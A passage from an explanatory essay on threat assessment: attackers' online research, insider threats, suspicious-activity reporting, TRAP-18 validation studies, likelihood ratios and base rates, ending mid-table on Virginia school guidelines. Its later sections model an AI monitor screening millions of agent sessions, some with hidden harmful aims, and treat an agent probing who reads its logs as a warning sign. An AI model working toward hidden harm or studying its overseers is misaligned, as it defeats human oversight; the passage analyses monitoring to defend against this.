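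Harder plans seem to have led people to search more. Among those who plotted against government targets, 83% had learned online, and their odds of having done so were 4.5 times those of people with civilian targets. The odds were also more than three times as high for people who used or planned to use a homemade bomb as for other attackers. People who planned arson or unarmed assaults were less likely to have learned online. A long search history may therefore be a better sign of a complicated plan than of a determined person, since someone who intends to stab a passer-by doesn't need to look anything up.

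Some searches were about permission, such as one offender's question to Google about when Islam allows a person to kill. Others had no visible connection to violence against anyone else. *Application of The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*, by Tassin and Allely, describes the searches of Anton Lundin Pettersson, who murdered three people at a Swedish school in October 2015. Two weeks before the attack, he took an online test for depression and looked up depressive disorders. He then watched videos of suicides and visited the website of an organisation that helps people with suicidal thoughts. Many people who are no danger to others make such searches, so someone who sees them in a log has good reason to offer help but very little reason to suspect a school attack.

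Gill and colleagues had no comparison group of harmless people, so their figures can't show how much weight a search deserves as evidence of harmful intent. A map of the Underground found on a convicted bomber's laptop looks like reconnaissance, but millions of commuters have looked at one too. To judge such a search, a researcher would need to know how often ordinary users of the same service make it. Chatbot companies are among the few organisations with logs that could show this.

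The data have other gaps. Gill and colleagues relied mainly on press reports, which rarely mention what a person did not look up, so they coded missing information as "no". The true share who learned online could be higher than 54%. They also had trouble establishing the order of events, which matters because a search made two years before someone decided to attack may have been idle curiosity rather than part of the planning.

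A search history also omits whatever happened offline. Offenders who learned online were more likely than other offenders to have met like-minded people in person. Gill and colleagues warn that an analyst who checks only online behaviour may miss face-to-face meetings where important parts of a plot developed.

### Insiders

The official criteria work best for judging outsiders. An insider, someone with authorised access to a building, a network or a set of secrets, may lawfully ask nearly everything an attacker would want to know. A systems administrator, for example, needs to know what the logs record and who reads them. All four examples of questioning and probing in the official guide appear to involve strangers, who were suspicious partly because they had no obvious need for the information.

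The rules for American defence contractors deal with part of this problem. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2021) requires companies whose staff have security clearances to report attempts to elicit information from them. Because elicitation is "subtle and difficult to recognize", it advises staff to report any suspicious conversation and let specialists assess it. The rules also cover anyone's attempt to get unauthorised access to classified information, which would include a colleague's. But an insider can learn a great deal from questions he is entitled to ask.

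Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He searched the bureau's case database for his name, his home address and "dead drop", a term for a hiding place where spies leave material for each other. A counterintelligence agent has ordinary reasons to look up dead drops. The searches for his own name and address are harder to explain by his work, though a nosy employee might make them too. The FBI identified him from a file it bought from a former Russian intelligence officer, not from these searches.

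An insider's job title is too broad a standard for judging whether their questions are a warning sign. An assessor can also compare the questions with the insider's current task and with what colleagues in the same job look up, and consider whether the insider's interest has shifted from the work to the people who check it. These rules of thumb come from practice, and they would also flag a conscientious auditor or a new employee who wants to understand how the organization works.

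An AI agent working with a company's credentials is in much the same position as an insider. It often has written instructions for a single task, which give an observer a narrower scope to judge it against than most job descriptions do. But a capable agent will sometimes have to look outside its task to do it properly.

### Whether the reports find plots

Tips from the public help stop attacks. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2010) used public sources to study plots against US targets between 1999 and 2009. ExecutiveGov reported that in a 2011 follow-up, the researchers counted 86 terrorist attacks and attempts, 68 of which were foiled, and found that 80% of the clues that helped came from police or the public. In most of the foiled plots, the first clue was a tip or something that police found during an apparently routine criminal investigation. Strom and colleagues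 acknowledged that public sources may understate what intelligence agencies contributed, according to The American Prospect's *Stopping Domestic Terror*.

The newer data from Jensen and colleagues support the same conclusion. Community tips alerted the authorities to nearly a third of the violent plots they foiled. But these tips included overheard remarks as well as suspicious behaviour, and threats were about eleven times as common as questioning in the plots overall, so many of the useful tips may have been reports of leakage. Some of the clues Strom and colleagues counted would not have qualified as suspicious activity reports.

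Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, gives another reason to doubt that reported questions uncover many plots. He found that the authorities usually stop a plot because they obtain very precise information about a particular group's plan. Skilled analysts much less often stop one by piecing together subtle clues that mean little separately, and a stranger's questions about a bus are that kind of clue.

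The reporting initiative's record is hard to judge. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2013), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the number of reports available in the shared systems had grown from 3,256 in January 2010 to 27,855 in October 2012. The FBI had opened more than 1,200 investigations based on them, roughly one for every twenty reports. The FBI didn't systematically track how many reports had led to an arrest or conviction, because it recorded investigations in a separate system with no link to the reports.

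GAO describes one success. Two Marines in Seattle reported that a driver had looked at their government number plate and tried to run them off the road. The FBI already had a related investigation, and police later arrested the driver for assault. The case shows that a report can add to an existing investigation, but trying to run a car off the road is much stronger evidence than asking a question.

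The Department of Homeland Security judged 69% of a sample of 3,044 reports to be useful or potentially useful for analysis. It checked whether the reports met the official criteria and contained enough detail, so the figure measures their quality, not how many of the people in them were dangerous. None of the officials whom GAO interviewed at seven FBI-led terrorism task forces thought the initiative had swamped them with irrelevant information. But the FBI had dealt with many false leads before. *Terror Queues* (2026), a slide presentation, quotes a Justice Department audit that found the "overwhelming majority" of about 108,000 potential threats the bureau documented between July 2004 and November 2007 had no connection to terrorism.

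According to Nextgov's *See Something Say Something Has Aided 2,000 Probes, But How Many Arrests?* (2013), the reports had aided 2,000 investigations by November 2013, and critics were still asking for the number of arrests and convictions.

### The civil-liberties objection

In 2014 five American citizens, none of whom had been charged with a crime, sued the government over reports about them. A report on the lead plaintiff, Wiley Gill, mentioned his conversion to Islam, his "pious demeanor" and his possible access to a game resembling a flight simulator. Another described Tariq Razak as a man of apparently Middle Eastern descent who had studied the entrances and exits of a train station, where, according to Courthouse News, he was waiting for his mother. Of the other three, one had photographed public art, one had photographed oil refineries, and one had tried to buy a large number of computers.

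In the ACLU's *Gill v. DOJ*, the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the programme in practice targets activity protected by the First Amendment and encourages racial and religious profiling. The plaintiffs wanted agencies to meet the "reasonable suspicion" standard, which federal rules already require before police store someone's details in a criminal intelligence system.

The government replies that the criteria concern behaviour, and that agencies should not base a report solely on race, religion or protected speech. Before taking part, fusion centres must have an approved privacy policy and train their staff in privacy. The government regards the reports as tips, which may prove unfounded, and argues that they don't have to meet the stricter rule for criminal intelligence.

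In *Wiley Gill v. DOJ* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit sided with the government, although it accepted that some reports, including those on the plaintiffs, fell short of reasonable suspicion. The ruling was narrow because the plaintiffs had challenged the standard only under the law on how agencies make rules. The court didn't decide whether the standard was constitutional, and it didn't have to decide whether the reports helped find terrorists.

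The safeguards depend on people applying them. Duque Franco (2019) grants in a law review article that the standard's wording protects privacy to some extent, but argues that agencies violate civil liberties in how they use it. GAO's review also describes how the FBI can receive reports that don't meet the standard, because the FBI's own guidelines are broader. One state's fusion centre had given the FBI about 270 reports over sixteen months, of which only about 10% met the criteria for the shared database.

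Analysts cannot gather the extra facts that a suspicious question requires without some intrusion. When the FBI looked into James Prigoff, the photographer of public art, agents went to his home and questioned a neighbour. Such visits would be easier to defend if the reports often uncovered plots, but when GAO reviewed the initiative, the FBI was not keeping the figures needed to show whether they did.

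## How well do warning signs separate people who attack from people who do not?

The value of a warning sign depends on how often people who go on to attack show it and how often comparable people who never attack show it. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second. Suppose 60% of attackers had researched a target, and 20% of the harmless people who came to police attention had done the same. The ratio would be 3, so an assessor who learned of such research would have some reason to worry more. If both rates were 60%, the ratio would be 1 and the sign would be useless, even though most attackers had shown it.

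Most research on threat assessment supplies only the first figure. *The Feasibility and Utility of The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)* (Allely and Wicks, 2022) reviewed 17 articles on TRAP-18. Six were case studies of single attackers. Only five of the other eleven compared people who had committed the kind of violence in question with people who had not, and two of those five seem to have used the same 56 people.

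### Studies of attackers alone

Every attacker in the six case studies showed between five and seven of the eight warning behaviours. All six men had planned the attack, fixated on a cause, identified with fighters or earlier attackers, and come to feel that violence was the only option left. None had threatened the target directly.

A researcher who knows that a man has killed people can find a warning sign in almost anything he did. The study of Anton Lundin Pettersson, the Swedish school attacker, lists novel aggression, meaning a first act of violence, because he had practised slicing a melon with his sword. A study of a 2018 shooting at a yoga studio in Florida coded the attack as creative and innovative because nobody had carried out that kind of attack at a yoga studio before. Allely and Wicks also point out that researchers could choose to write about the attackers who seem to fit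 the tool.

Larger samples make that kind of selection harder. In 2016, Meloy and Gill coded 111 lone-actor terrorists from the United States and Europe and found that 70% showed at least half of the TRAP-18's items. The attackers who succeeded were less likely to have shown pathway behaviour than those who were stopped. Visible planning may have helped get the others caught, although Meloy and Gill warn that tips, police work or luck could also explain the difference.

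In another of the reviewed studies, Brugh and colleagues applied the TRAP-18's rules to 77 jihadist lone actors. The rules flagged 74 of them for monitoring or active management and missed three. Because the sample included no harmless people, the result can't show that the TRAP-18 did better than a rule that flagged everybody, which would have caught all 77.

Kupper and Meloy (2021), in *TRAP-18 Indicators Validated Through the Forensic Linguistic Analysis of Targeted Violence Manifestos*, tested whether an assessor could apply the TRAP-18 to language alone. They collected 30 manifestos by lone offenders, 24 written and six spoken, the shortest 26 words long. They marked an item as present only if the manifesto contained evidence of it. For example, Jared Cano, who planned to bomb his former high school in Florida, was angry that the school had expelled him. He didn't mention this in his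 manifesto, so they marked the item for a thwarted career as absent.

Even with this restriction, Kupper and Meloy found 17 of the 18 items in at least one manifesto, and an average of 4.5 warning behaviours per manifesto. Identification appeared in 93% of the manifestos, fixation in 90% and last resort in 87%. Leakage appeared in all of them, but only because publishing such a manifesto counts as leakage.

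A reader can apply the tool to a text without knowing anything else about its writer, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to read an AI system's written reasoning in a similar way. But this doesn't show that the items distinguish dangerous writers from harmless ones, because everyone in the sample had attacked or planned to. The sample also included only manifestos that justified violence by stating a grievance, a belief or a violent intention, and several of the tool's items look for much the same things. To test whether the items separate the two groups, Kupper and Meloy would have needed a second set of equally angry texts by people who never hurt anyone.

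The way cases come to light can also make a warning sign look more common than it is. *Perceived Proximal Warning Behaviors in Cases of Severe Targeted Violence* (Ahlig, Allwinn and colleagues, 2025) cites research by the Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center on planned school attacks that somebody stopped, in which 94% of the students had told others about their plans. But people often discover a plot because the student talked about it, so a student who told nobody was less likely to be in the sample.

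Another problem with studies of attackers is that investigators learn much of what they know after the attack. To try to avoid this, Ahlig and colleagues used police and court files on 11 attacks at German schools between 1999 and 2013, and coded only behaviour that another person had noticed at the time, so a diary that police found afterwards didn't count. In every case, somebody had noticed another warning sign before the first leakage or direct threat. The first leakage came between 70 days and 5.7 years before the attack.

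Some of these early signs would have been hard to act on. In one case, the first behaviour that the coders counted as a warning sign occurred when the future attacker was four years old. They sometimes counted the absence of a reaction too. For example, they took a pupil's failure to respond when others attacked him as a sign of fixation on injustice. A teacher who saw a child fail to hit back would have had no reason to think of a massacre. Ahlig and colleagues conclude that people can usually recognise these signs only in a wider context, for example if they know that the pupil is going through a personal crisis. Their study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many other pupils in a crisis behaved in the same way.

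### Whether assessors agree with each other

If two assessors read the same file and mark different signs, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers often measure agreement between assessors with the kappa statistic, which is 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they agree on everything.

Raters mostly agree well when they score the warning signs. Meloy and colleagues reported an average agreement of 0.895 for 22 terrorists in Europe. In a study of the American sovereign citizen movement, whose members deny that the government has legal authority over them, agreement between two raters averaged 0.69 on the warning behaviours and 0.81 on the long-standing characteristics. Ahlig and colleagues reported 0.89 for the German school cases.

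These figures need some caution because assessors can also agree that an item is unknown. Brugh's team agreed very closely, but on average they marked nine of the 18 items as unknown for each attacker, because press reports and other public sources seldom covered such things as the attacker's state of mind. When German researchers applied the tool to the prison files of 40 people with suspected Islamist links, they also lacked the information to assess 41% of the warning behaviours.

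The raters in the TRAP-18 studies were researchers working on closed cases with plenty of time. According to Allely and Wicks, nobody had tested how well police officers or clinicians agree when they use the tool in routine work. Meloy, who developed the TRAP-18 and earns income from it, co-authored six of the eleven larger studies. In some of these, including the main comparison of attackers with non-attackers, the researchers settled their codings by discussion and didn't measure agreement.

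### Attackers compared with other people of concern

A comparison group is needed to show how common warning signs are among people who do not attack. The table shows four studies that had a comparison group. Allely and Wicks describe the three on terrorism and extremism, and Ahlig and colleagues and Almond and colleagues describe the one on schools.

| Violent group | Comparison group | Warning behaviours more common in the violent group | Leakage |
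|---|---|---|---|
| School attackers | Pupils who had said something threatening or worrying but had no intent to attack (31 people in both groups together) | Pathway, fixation, identification, novel aggression, last resort | No difference |
| 33 terrorist attackers in North America | 23 people whom the authorities considered a security concern | Pathway, identification, energy burst, last resort | No difference |
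| 20 Islamist attackers in Germany | 60 people with convictions for financing terrorism, spreading propaganda or travelling to join a group | Pathway, novel aggression, energy burst, last resort | No difference |
| 30 violent sovereign citizen cases in the United States | 28 non-violent criminal cases from the same movement | Pathway, identification, leakage, last resort | More common |

Only pathway behaviour and last resort were more common among the violent people in all four studies. The finding for pathway behaviour is partly circular, because the definition includes carrying out an attack as well as preparing for one. Anyone known to have planned and attempted an attack will almost automatically have the sign. An assessor would like to know how many people start planning and then give up, but these studies weren't designed to measure that.

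The North American study, which Meloy and colleagues published in 2019, is the best known of the four. Its comparison group was 23 people from the caseloads of police and mental health agencies. The agencies had judged ten of them to have no intent to attack and had successfully managed the other 13 for at least two years. The coders knew which group each person was in, and knew some of the people well. The attackers were on average 39 years old and the comparison group 27, and the coders found a mental disorder in 48% of the attackers but 94% of the comparison group. The difference in mental disorder probably reflects where the researchers found their comparison group more than what makes someone attack.

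The review's percentages for this study are not safe to use for calculating likelihood ratios. They are 80% and 20% for pathway behaviour, 65% and 35% for identification, and 74% and 26% for energy burst. Each pair adds up to 100%, so the figures probably show how the people with a sign were divided between the two groups, not how common the sign was in each group, which a likelihood ratio requires.

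Goodwill and Meloy reanalysed what appears to be the same group of people. The attackers had more warning behaviours than the non-attackers, but the two groups had similar numbers of long-standing characteristics and similar totals across all 18 items. This supports the TRAP-18's practice of giving more weight to a person's current behaviour than to his history.

The German study used a better method. Its four raters didn't know which group a person belonged to, although they may have been able to guess when a file described preparations for a bombing. The tool identified 16 of the 20 attackers (80%) and correctly cleared 93% of the 60 others, wrongly flagging about four. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 12. The researchers may have underestimated the tool's accuracy, because nine people in the comparison group had taken part in acts of war or used weapons of war abroad. But they didn't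 check how far the raters agreed, and 20 attackers is a small sample to estimate from.

In the sovereign citizen study, a statistical model based on the tool classified 44 of the 58 cases (76%) correctly, compared with 30 if every case had been called violent. However, the "violent" cases included standoffs, car chases and threats as well as shootings, and a driver who flees from the police has not necessarily planned anything. This may be one reason why novel aggression and energy burst were less common in the violent cases than in the non-violent ones, the opposite of the German result.

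All these comparisons also rely on more thorough investigations of attackers than of harmless people. After an attack, police search the attacker's home, read his messages and interview people who knew him, and journalists do much the same. Some signs may therefore look more common in attackers only because investigators looked harder for them.

Brugh's study found leakage in 35% of the American attackers but only 13% of the European ones. Nine of the American cases involved sting operations, in which undercover officers or informants record what a suspect says, compared with one of the European cases. The Americans may have talked more about their plans, but the authorities were also more likely to have been listening, which could explain part of the difference.

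### Why leakage gives mixed results

Leakage is very common among attackers, but it separated attackers from non-attackers in only one of the four comparisons. This may be largely because of how people got into the comparison groups. The pupils in the school study were included because they had said something threatening or worrying. If everyone in a sample attracted attention by making such statements, the statements can't do much to distinguish the dangerous members from the rest, even if they distinguish the whole sample from the general population.

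The same problem would affect a threat assessment team. If a school refers pupils to the team only when someone reports a violent remark, nearly every file will contain one, so the team will have to use other signs to decide which pupils to worry about. Violent remarks still matter, because the school relies on them to decide which pupils to refer.

Selection doesn't explain everything, because leakage also made no clear difference in the German study, where the comparison group came from the courts and its members had not needed to talk about an attack to end up there. Leakage is also easy to miss, since a researcher who works from court files and newspapers will learn about a remark only if the person who heard it later told someone.

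### A survey of 257 people who had made threats

Almond and colleagues provide the most useful numbers on individual signs because they published counts for both groups. They used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, to survey people who said they had made an explicit threat of violence, in speech or writing, between 2015 and 2020. They excluded threats made just before an assault, such as a robber's threat to a victim, so that there was time for other signs to appear.

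Of the 257 people in the final sample, 133 said they had gone on to commit or attempt violence, and 124 said they had not. The violent respondents reported an average of 5.31 of the eight warning behaviours, and the others reported 2.05. Direct threats account for much of the nonviolent group's average, since most people in both groups had threatened the target directly. Without direct threats, the averages are about 4.5 and 1.3 out of seven.

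Most percentages in the paper's table are shares of the whole sample rather than of each group. For example, the table lists pathway behaviour at 35% for violent respondents, but 91 of those 133 respondents reported it, which is 68%. The rates below come from the counts for each group.

| Warning behaviour | Later violent (133 people) | Not violent (124 people) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
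| Leakage | 81 (61%) | 17 (14%) | 4.4 |
| Novel aggression | 83 (62%) | 19 (15%) | 4.1 |
| Identification | 82 (62%) | 20 (16%) | 3.8 |
| Energy burst | 86 (65%) | 21 (17%) | 3.8 |
| Pathway | 91 (68%) | 23 (19%) | 3.7 |
| Last resort | 81 (61%) | 23 (19%) | 3.3 |
| Fixation | 89 (67%) | 38 (31%) | 2.2 |
| Direct threat | 111 (83%) | 91 (73%) | 1.1 |

For pathway behaviour, the ratio is 91/133 divided by 23/124, or 0.684 divided by 0.185, which is about 3.7. For leakage, it is 81/133 divided by 17/124, or 0.609 divided by 0.137, which is about 4.4. With a sample of this size, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 5.4 for pathway behaviour and from 2.8 to 7 for leakage, so the difference between 3.7 and 4.4 means little.

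The absence of a sign is also evidence, though weaker. About 32% of the violent respondents reported no research or planning, compared with 81% of the others, a ratio of about 0.4. Assessors are rarely certain that a person has done no planning. Certainty would give them some reason to worry less, but they would still be wrong about many people.

Direct threats hardly separated the groups. This fits the explanation of the mixed results for leakage, because everyone had to have made some kind of threat to be included in the sample. It is also a problem for the TRAP-18's rule that a single warning behaviour justifies active management. The rule would have put at least 91 of the sample's 124 non-violent people under active management for their direct threats alone.

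Because the signs tend to occur in the same people, an assessor can't multiply their ratios. If pathway behaviour and leakage were independent within each group, the ratio for a person who showed both would be 3.7 times 4.4, or about 16. With the correlations that Almond and colleagues report, it is about 8.

The researchers used stepwise regression, which adds one sign at a time until another would no longer improve the prediction. It kept pathway behaviour, energy burst and novel aggression. With the other two signs held constant, the odds of violence were 3.95 times as high in people with pathway behaviour as in people without it. The equivalent odds ratios were 3.49 for energy burst and 2.91 for novel aggression. Pathway behaviour had an odds ratio of about 11 when considered alone, so it shared much of its predictive power with the other two signs.

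Leakage had the highest likelihood ratio but dropped out of the model, which means it adds little once an assessor knows about the other three signs. It is still informative when a team knows nothing else, and teams often hear about leakage first.

### Why the survey is not a forecast

Almond and colleagues asked people in a single survey what they had done before and after the threat, so the study did not test whether the warning signs could predict violence. People who became violent may remember their preparations better than people who did not, who may have forgotten, for example, that they once looked up the target's address. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that collecting everything in one survey may have inflated the links between the answers. For example, a respondent who ticked "yes" to every question to finish quickly would be counted as a violent person with all eight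 signs.

The researchers tried to remove careless respondents by asking about the person's relationship to the victim at the beginning and again at the end, and excluding anyone who gave two different answers. This removed 88 of 345 people, about a quarter, which suggests that carelessness was common. It is also surprising that 24 of the remaining respondents reported an actual or attempted homicide, in a sample where 95% had at least some higher education.

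Part of the result may simply reflect that people who had recently been violent were more likely to be violent again, because the survey questions for two of the three signs kept in the regression mentioned violence. The question about energy burst asked whether people had become more energetic or had increased the frequency of their "violent or non-violent behaviour", and the one about novel aggression asked about a first act of aggression or violence.

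The outcome was also much broader than targeted violence. It included pushing, spitting and throwing objects, planned or not. Signs that precede a shove after an argument with a neighbour may not precede an assassination.

Slightly more than half of the sample had been violent. Of the 114 people who reported pathway behaviour, 91 (80%) were in the violent group, but that percentage would be far lower in a population where hardly anyone attacks. A likelihood ratio depends less directly on the proportion of violent people, but it does depend on who the harmless people are. The 124 non-violent respondents had all made threats. Harmless people who had never threatened anyone might show these signs less often, which would make the ratios higher, while other groups, such as members of an extremist forum, might show some of them more often.

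### Following people forward

A better test would record the signs first, then wait to see who becomes violent. Allely and Wicks found no study that had done this with the TRAP-18 in real cases. The closest was a Spanish study in which García-Andrade and colleagues examined whether TRAP-18 scores predicted later extremist violence among 44 men with severe mental illness and a prison history.

The study reported an area under the curve of 1.00 for the tool, but only two of the 44 men had committed extremist violence. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen person who became violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.00 means that every person who became violent scored higher than every person who didn't. A third violent man with a score in the middle of the group would have lowered the figure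 to about 0.83.

The same sample shows why research on ordinary violence has progressed further. Thirteen of the men committed a new act of violence, so a researcher testing a general tool would have had more than six times as many cases. The HCR-20, which Almond and colleagues describe as the most widely used tool of its kind worldwide, is meant for this broader outcome. Clinicians can test it by rating patients or prisoners and counting assaults over the next few years. But a good result for the HCR-20 in a secure hospital wouldn't show that the eight warning behaviours can predict a planned attack.

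Intervention also makes it hard to measure how well warning signs work. A team that sees a serious warning sign is supposed to act on it. If police take away a man's guns and he never attacks anyone, the sign may have been a false alarm or the police may have prevented a murder. The North American study had this problem with the 13 people whom the authorities had managed. Meloy and colleagues had too few cases to analyse them separately from the ten who were judged to have no intent, so they combined the two groups as non-attackers.

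Almond and colleagues want researchers to work with the police and follow people from the moment a threat is reported, for as long as is ethical. Officers would need to record which signs they saw before anyone knew the outcome, and what they did in response. Without a record of the response, nobody could later tell a harmless person from a dangerous one whom the police had stopped.

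## Why are most warnings false alarms, and how do assessors act on them?

Planned attacks are so rare that most people who show even a fairly good warning sign will never attack anyone.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the likelihood ratio. It is simplest to write with odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before seeing the sign × likelihood ratio

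Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 people a team hears about would go on to attack. The prior odds, before anyone looks for signs, are then 1 to 999. In the survey by Almond and colleagues, pathway behaviour had a likelihood ratio of 3.7. If the team learns that someone has researched a target, the posterior odds are therefore 3.7 to 999. That is a probability of 3.7 / (3.7 + 999), or about 0.4%.

At the same rates, a population of 100,000 would include 100 attackers, about 68 of whom would show pathway behaviour. Roughly 18,500 of the other 99,900 people, or about 18.5%, would show it too. The team would have about 270 harmless people on its list for every attacker.

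Suppose the team also hears that the person has told a friend about wanting to hurt the target. Also multiplying by the ratio for leakage, 4.4, would give a probability of 1.6%, which is too high because the two signs tend to occur together. An angry man who looks up his former boss's address is also more likely to tell friends that he wants to hurt the boss, whether or not he would ever do it.

Since the team already knows about the research, it should compare only violent and non-violent people who had done some. The correlations in the survey imply that about 78% of the violent respondents with pathway behaviour had also leaked, against about 35% of the non-violent ones. Leakage therefore multiplies this person's odds of violence by only about 2.3, which brings the probability to about 0.8%.

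These figures illustrate the method and don't estimate anyone's real risk, because the base rate is assumed and the survey counted shoving as violence. Even with a much better sign, most warnings would still be false alarms. The German study of Islamist attackers implied a ratio of about 12 for the whole TRAP-18, which would raise a risk of 1 in 1,000 to only 1.2%.

### Who is being watched, for what and for how long

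A tool that is nearly useless in one population can be quite informative in another where the outcome is more common. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of studies, found likelihood ratios between 6 and 10. In the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, at most 0.10% of the people flagged by the algorithms would die by suicide. Among patients leaving hospital after treatment for self-harm, where the rate is 2%, the figure would be between 11% and 17%.

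Ordinary violence is also common enough that a smaller share of warnings are false alarms. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations* cites a meta-analysis in which violence risk tools had a median positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who went on to be violent) of around 41%.

A team can therefore reach very different probabilities for the same pupil, depending on which outcome it is assessing. In *Student attacks following a school threat assessment*, Kerere, Cornell and colleagues (2025) studied 14,126 threat assessment cases from Florida schools. An attack followed in 1,533 of them (10.9%), but only 38 involved a serious injury. With these base rates, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 3.7 would raise the probability of any attack to about 31% and the probability of a serious injury to about 1%.

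Shorter time windows make false alarms more common. If a doctor predicts that a patient will die by suicide this week and the patient does so in three months, the prediction still counts as a false alarm. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) models this for people recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals. It estimates about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over a year, 660 over a week and 4,600 over a single day. Threat assessors face the same difficulty because they often have to judge whether someone is about to act.

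### A monitor that watches ten million sessions

The same arithmetic applies to an AI system. In an invented example, a company's AI agents run 10 million sessions, and in 10 of them the agent is working toward harm. The company's monitor flags 99% of the harmful sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 990, far higher than any in the research on human attackers.

The monitor would still produce about 10 true flags and 10,000 false ones. Checking them at ten minutes each would take one person about ten months of full-time work.

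A second review helps a great deal if it is independent, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge a harmless session the monitor wrongly flagged than any other harmless session. Suppose the reviewer recognises 90% of the hostile sessions and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows the warnings that would remain, both in this case and if the reviewer tended to make the same mistakes as the monitor and wrongly confirmed 30% of the harmless sessions.

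| Stage | Hostile sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| After the monitor | 9.9 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| After an independent reviewer | 8.9 | about 100 | 8% |
| After a reviewer who makes similar mistakes | 8.9 | about 3,000 | 0.3% |

A second review can have the same problem as correlated warning signs. If the monitor flags an agent for asking who reads the logs, a similar model that reviews only the same question adds little. A reviewer who checks something else, such as the agent's instructions or what it did with the answer, is more likely to catch a false alarm. Each stage also misses some true cases, about one of the ten in this example.

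The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate of hostile sessions, which nobody knows. If the agent were working toward harm in 1 session in 1,000, about half of the same monitor's flags would be correct before any review.

Tests of monitors can hide the problem of false alarms because they usually contain a far larger share of bad cases than real use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 sequences of actions in matched pairs, one ethical and one with a hidden unethical aim. A monitor reads only the steps before the openly unethical one, such as a change to the scoring of PhD applications before someone rigs the admissions. Human readers scored 0.907 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many bad cases they caught with how often their flags were right, after the researchers excluded readers who scored below 0.3. One small model scored 0.667, the same score a monitor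 would get by flagging every sequence.

A monitor about as accurate as the human readers would catch 91% of the bad cases and wrongly flag 9% of the good ones. In the invented company, it would raise about 900,000 false alarms while catching nine hostile sessions. For this reason, *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports how often a monitor misses misbehaviour separately from how often it flags harmless behaviour. With both figures, a developer can work out how many false alarms to expect at any base rate.

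### Prevention instead of prediction

Threat assessors mostly accept that when an event is rare, most warnings of it will be false alarms. Allely and Wicks open their review of the TRAP-18 by conceding that targeted violence is probably too rare to predict accurately. They argue that it can still be prevented if assessors concentrate on facts about behaviour and have a way to manage the threat.

A step is worth taking if the good it does when the person is dangerous, multiplied by the odds of an attack, is greater than the harm it does when the person is harmless. With pathway behaviour and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds were about 1 to 270, so a step would have to do at least 270 times as much good in a true case as harm in a false one. If the step prevented only one attack in ten, the good of preventing an attack would have to be at least 2,700 times the harm in a false case.

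Phoning a pupil's parents probably passes this test when the feared harm is murder. Expelling 270 harmless pupils to remove one who is dangerous is much harder to defend. Some steps may do no net harm, because counselling can help a miserable teenager who would never have hurt anyone.

The same comparison applies to the 10,000 flagged AI sessions. The company could hold any file deletion until a person approved it, which would delay most customers by a few minutes. Closing every flagged account would instead punish about 1,000 innocent customers for each hostile session. Chatbot companies face a harder version of this choice when they set a threshold for calling the police about a user.

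Teismann and colleagues describe a similar approach to treating suicidal patients, in which the clinician asks what is driving the crisis and what the patient needs, without estimating the risk of death. But they acknowledge that it offers less guidance on when to act, or with whom. A school with one counsellor and thirty pupils whom staff are worried about still has to decide whom to see first, which requires some kind of prediction.

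### The Virginia school guidelines

American schools have tried this approach on a large scale. *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) cites a national report that counted more than 480,000 student threats of physical attack in the 2007–2008 school year. Many schools had "zero tolerance" policies and typically removed the student at once, whatever the threat meant. One district dropped such a policy after it led to 50 suspensions in six weeks, mostly of children in kindergarten through third grade.

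The psychologist Dewey Cornell and his colleagues at the University of Virginia wrote guidelines as an alternative. The Virginia Youth Violence Project's *Threat Assessment Research Publications* collects their studies. The guidelines ask a school team to separate transient threats from substantive ones. A transient threat is an outburst of anger or a bad joke by a pupil who has no lasting intention to hurt anyone. If the intention to hurt someone continues beyond the incident, the threat is substantive. The team also treats a threat as substantive if it can't tell which kind it is.

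The team leader starts by interviewing the pupil and any witnesses to find out what the pupil meant. Most cases end there, with an explanation and an apology. Signs that a threat is substantive include specific details, preparation, a weapon or a written plan, but no single sign is proof. If the pupil made a substantive threat to beat someone up, the team warns the pupil, arranges supervision, and contacts the parents and the intended victim. A substantive threat to kill, rape or severely injure someone leads to a mental health evaluation, a possible police investigation and a written safety plan.

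Assessors therefore reserve the more demanding steps for the cases that look most serious. The University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research* reports that when schools first tried the guidelines, 70% of 188 threats turned out to be transient.

Classifying a threat as transient or substantive is a prediction about whether someone will try to carry it out, and a later study of 844 cases tested that prediction. Raters who read 148 of the case descriptions agreed on 70% of them, with a kappa of 0.53, well below the figures for the TRAP-18. Pupils attempted to carry out only 2.5% of the threats, but substantive threats were 36 times more likely than transient ones to lead to an attempt. The study used the teams' own records, and a team that already knew of an attempt may have been more likely to call the threat substantive, which would inflate the difference.

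Even a distinction this strong leaves many false alarms. If all of the roughly 21 attempts had followed substantive threats, and 30% of threats had been substantive, as in the first trial of the guidelines, more than nine in ten substantive threats would still not have led to an attempt.

### The randomised trial

The Virginia Youth Violence Project reprints Cornell, Allen and Fan's 2012 randomised trial of the guidelines. They split the 40 schools of one district in south-eastern Virginia by coin toss. Staff at 20 schools attended a one-day workshop at the start of the year. The other 20 carried on as before and had their training a year later.

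The workshop taught that threat assessments are not designed to predict violence, and that a pupil would kill someone at the average school about once every 12,000 years. The researchers then followed what happened to the 201 pupils who made threats during the year, 100 of them in the trained schools.

| What happened after the threat | Trained schools | Other schools |
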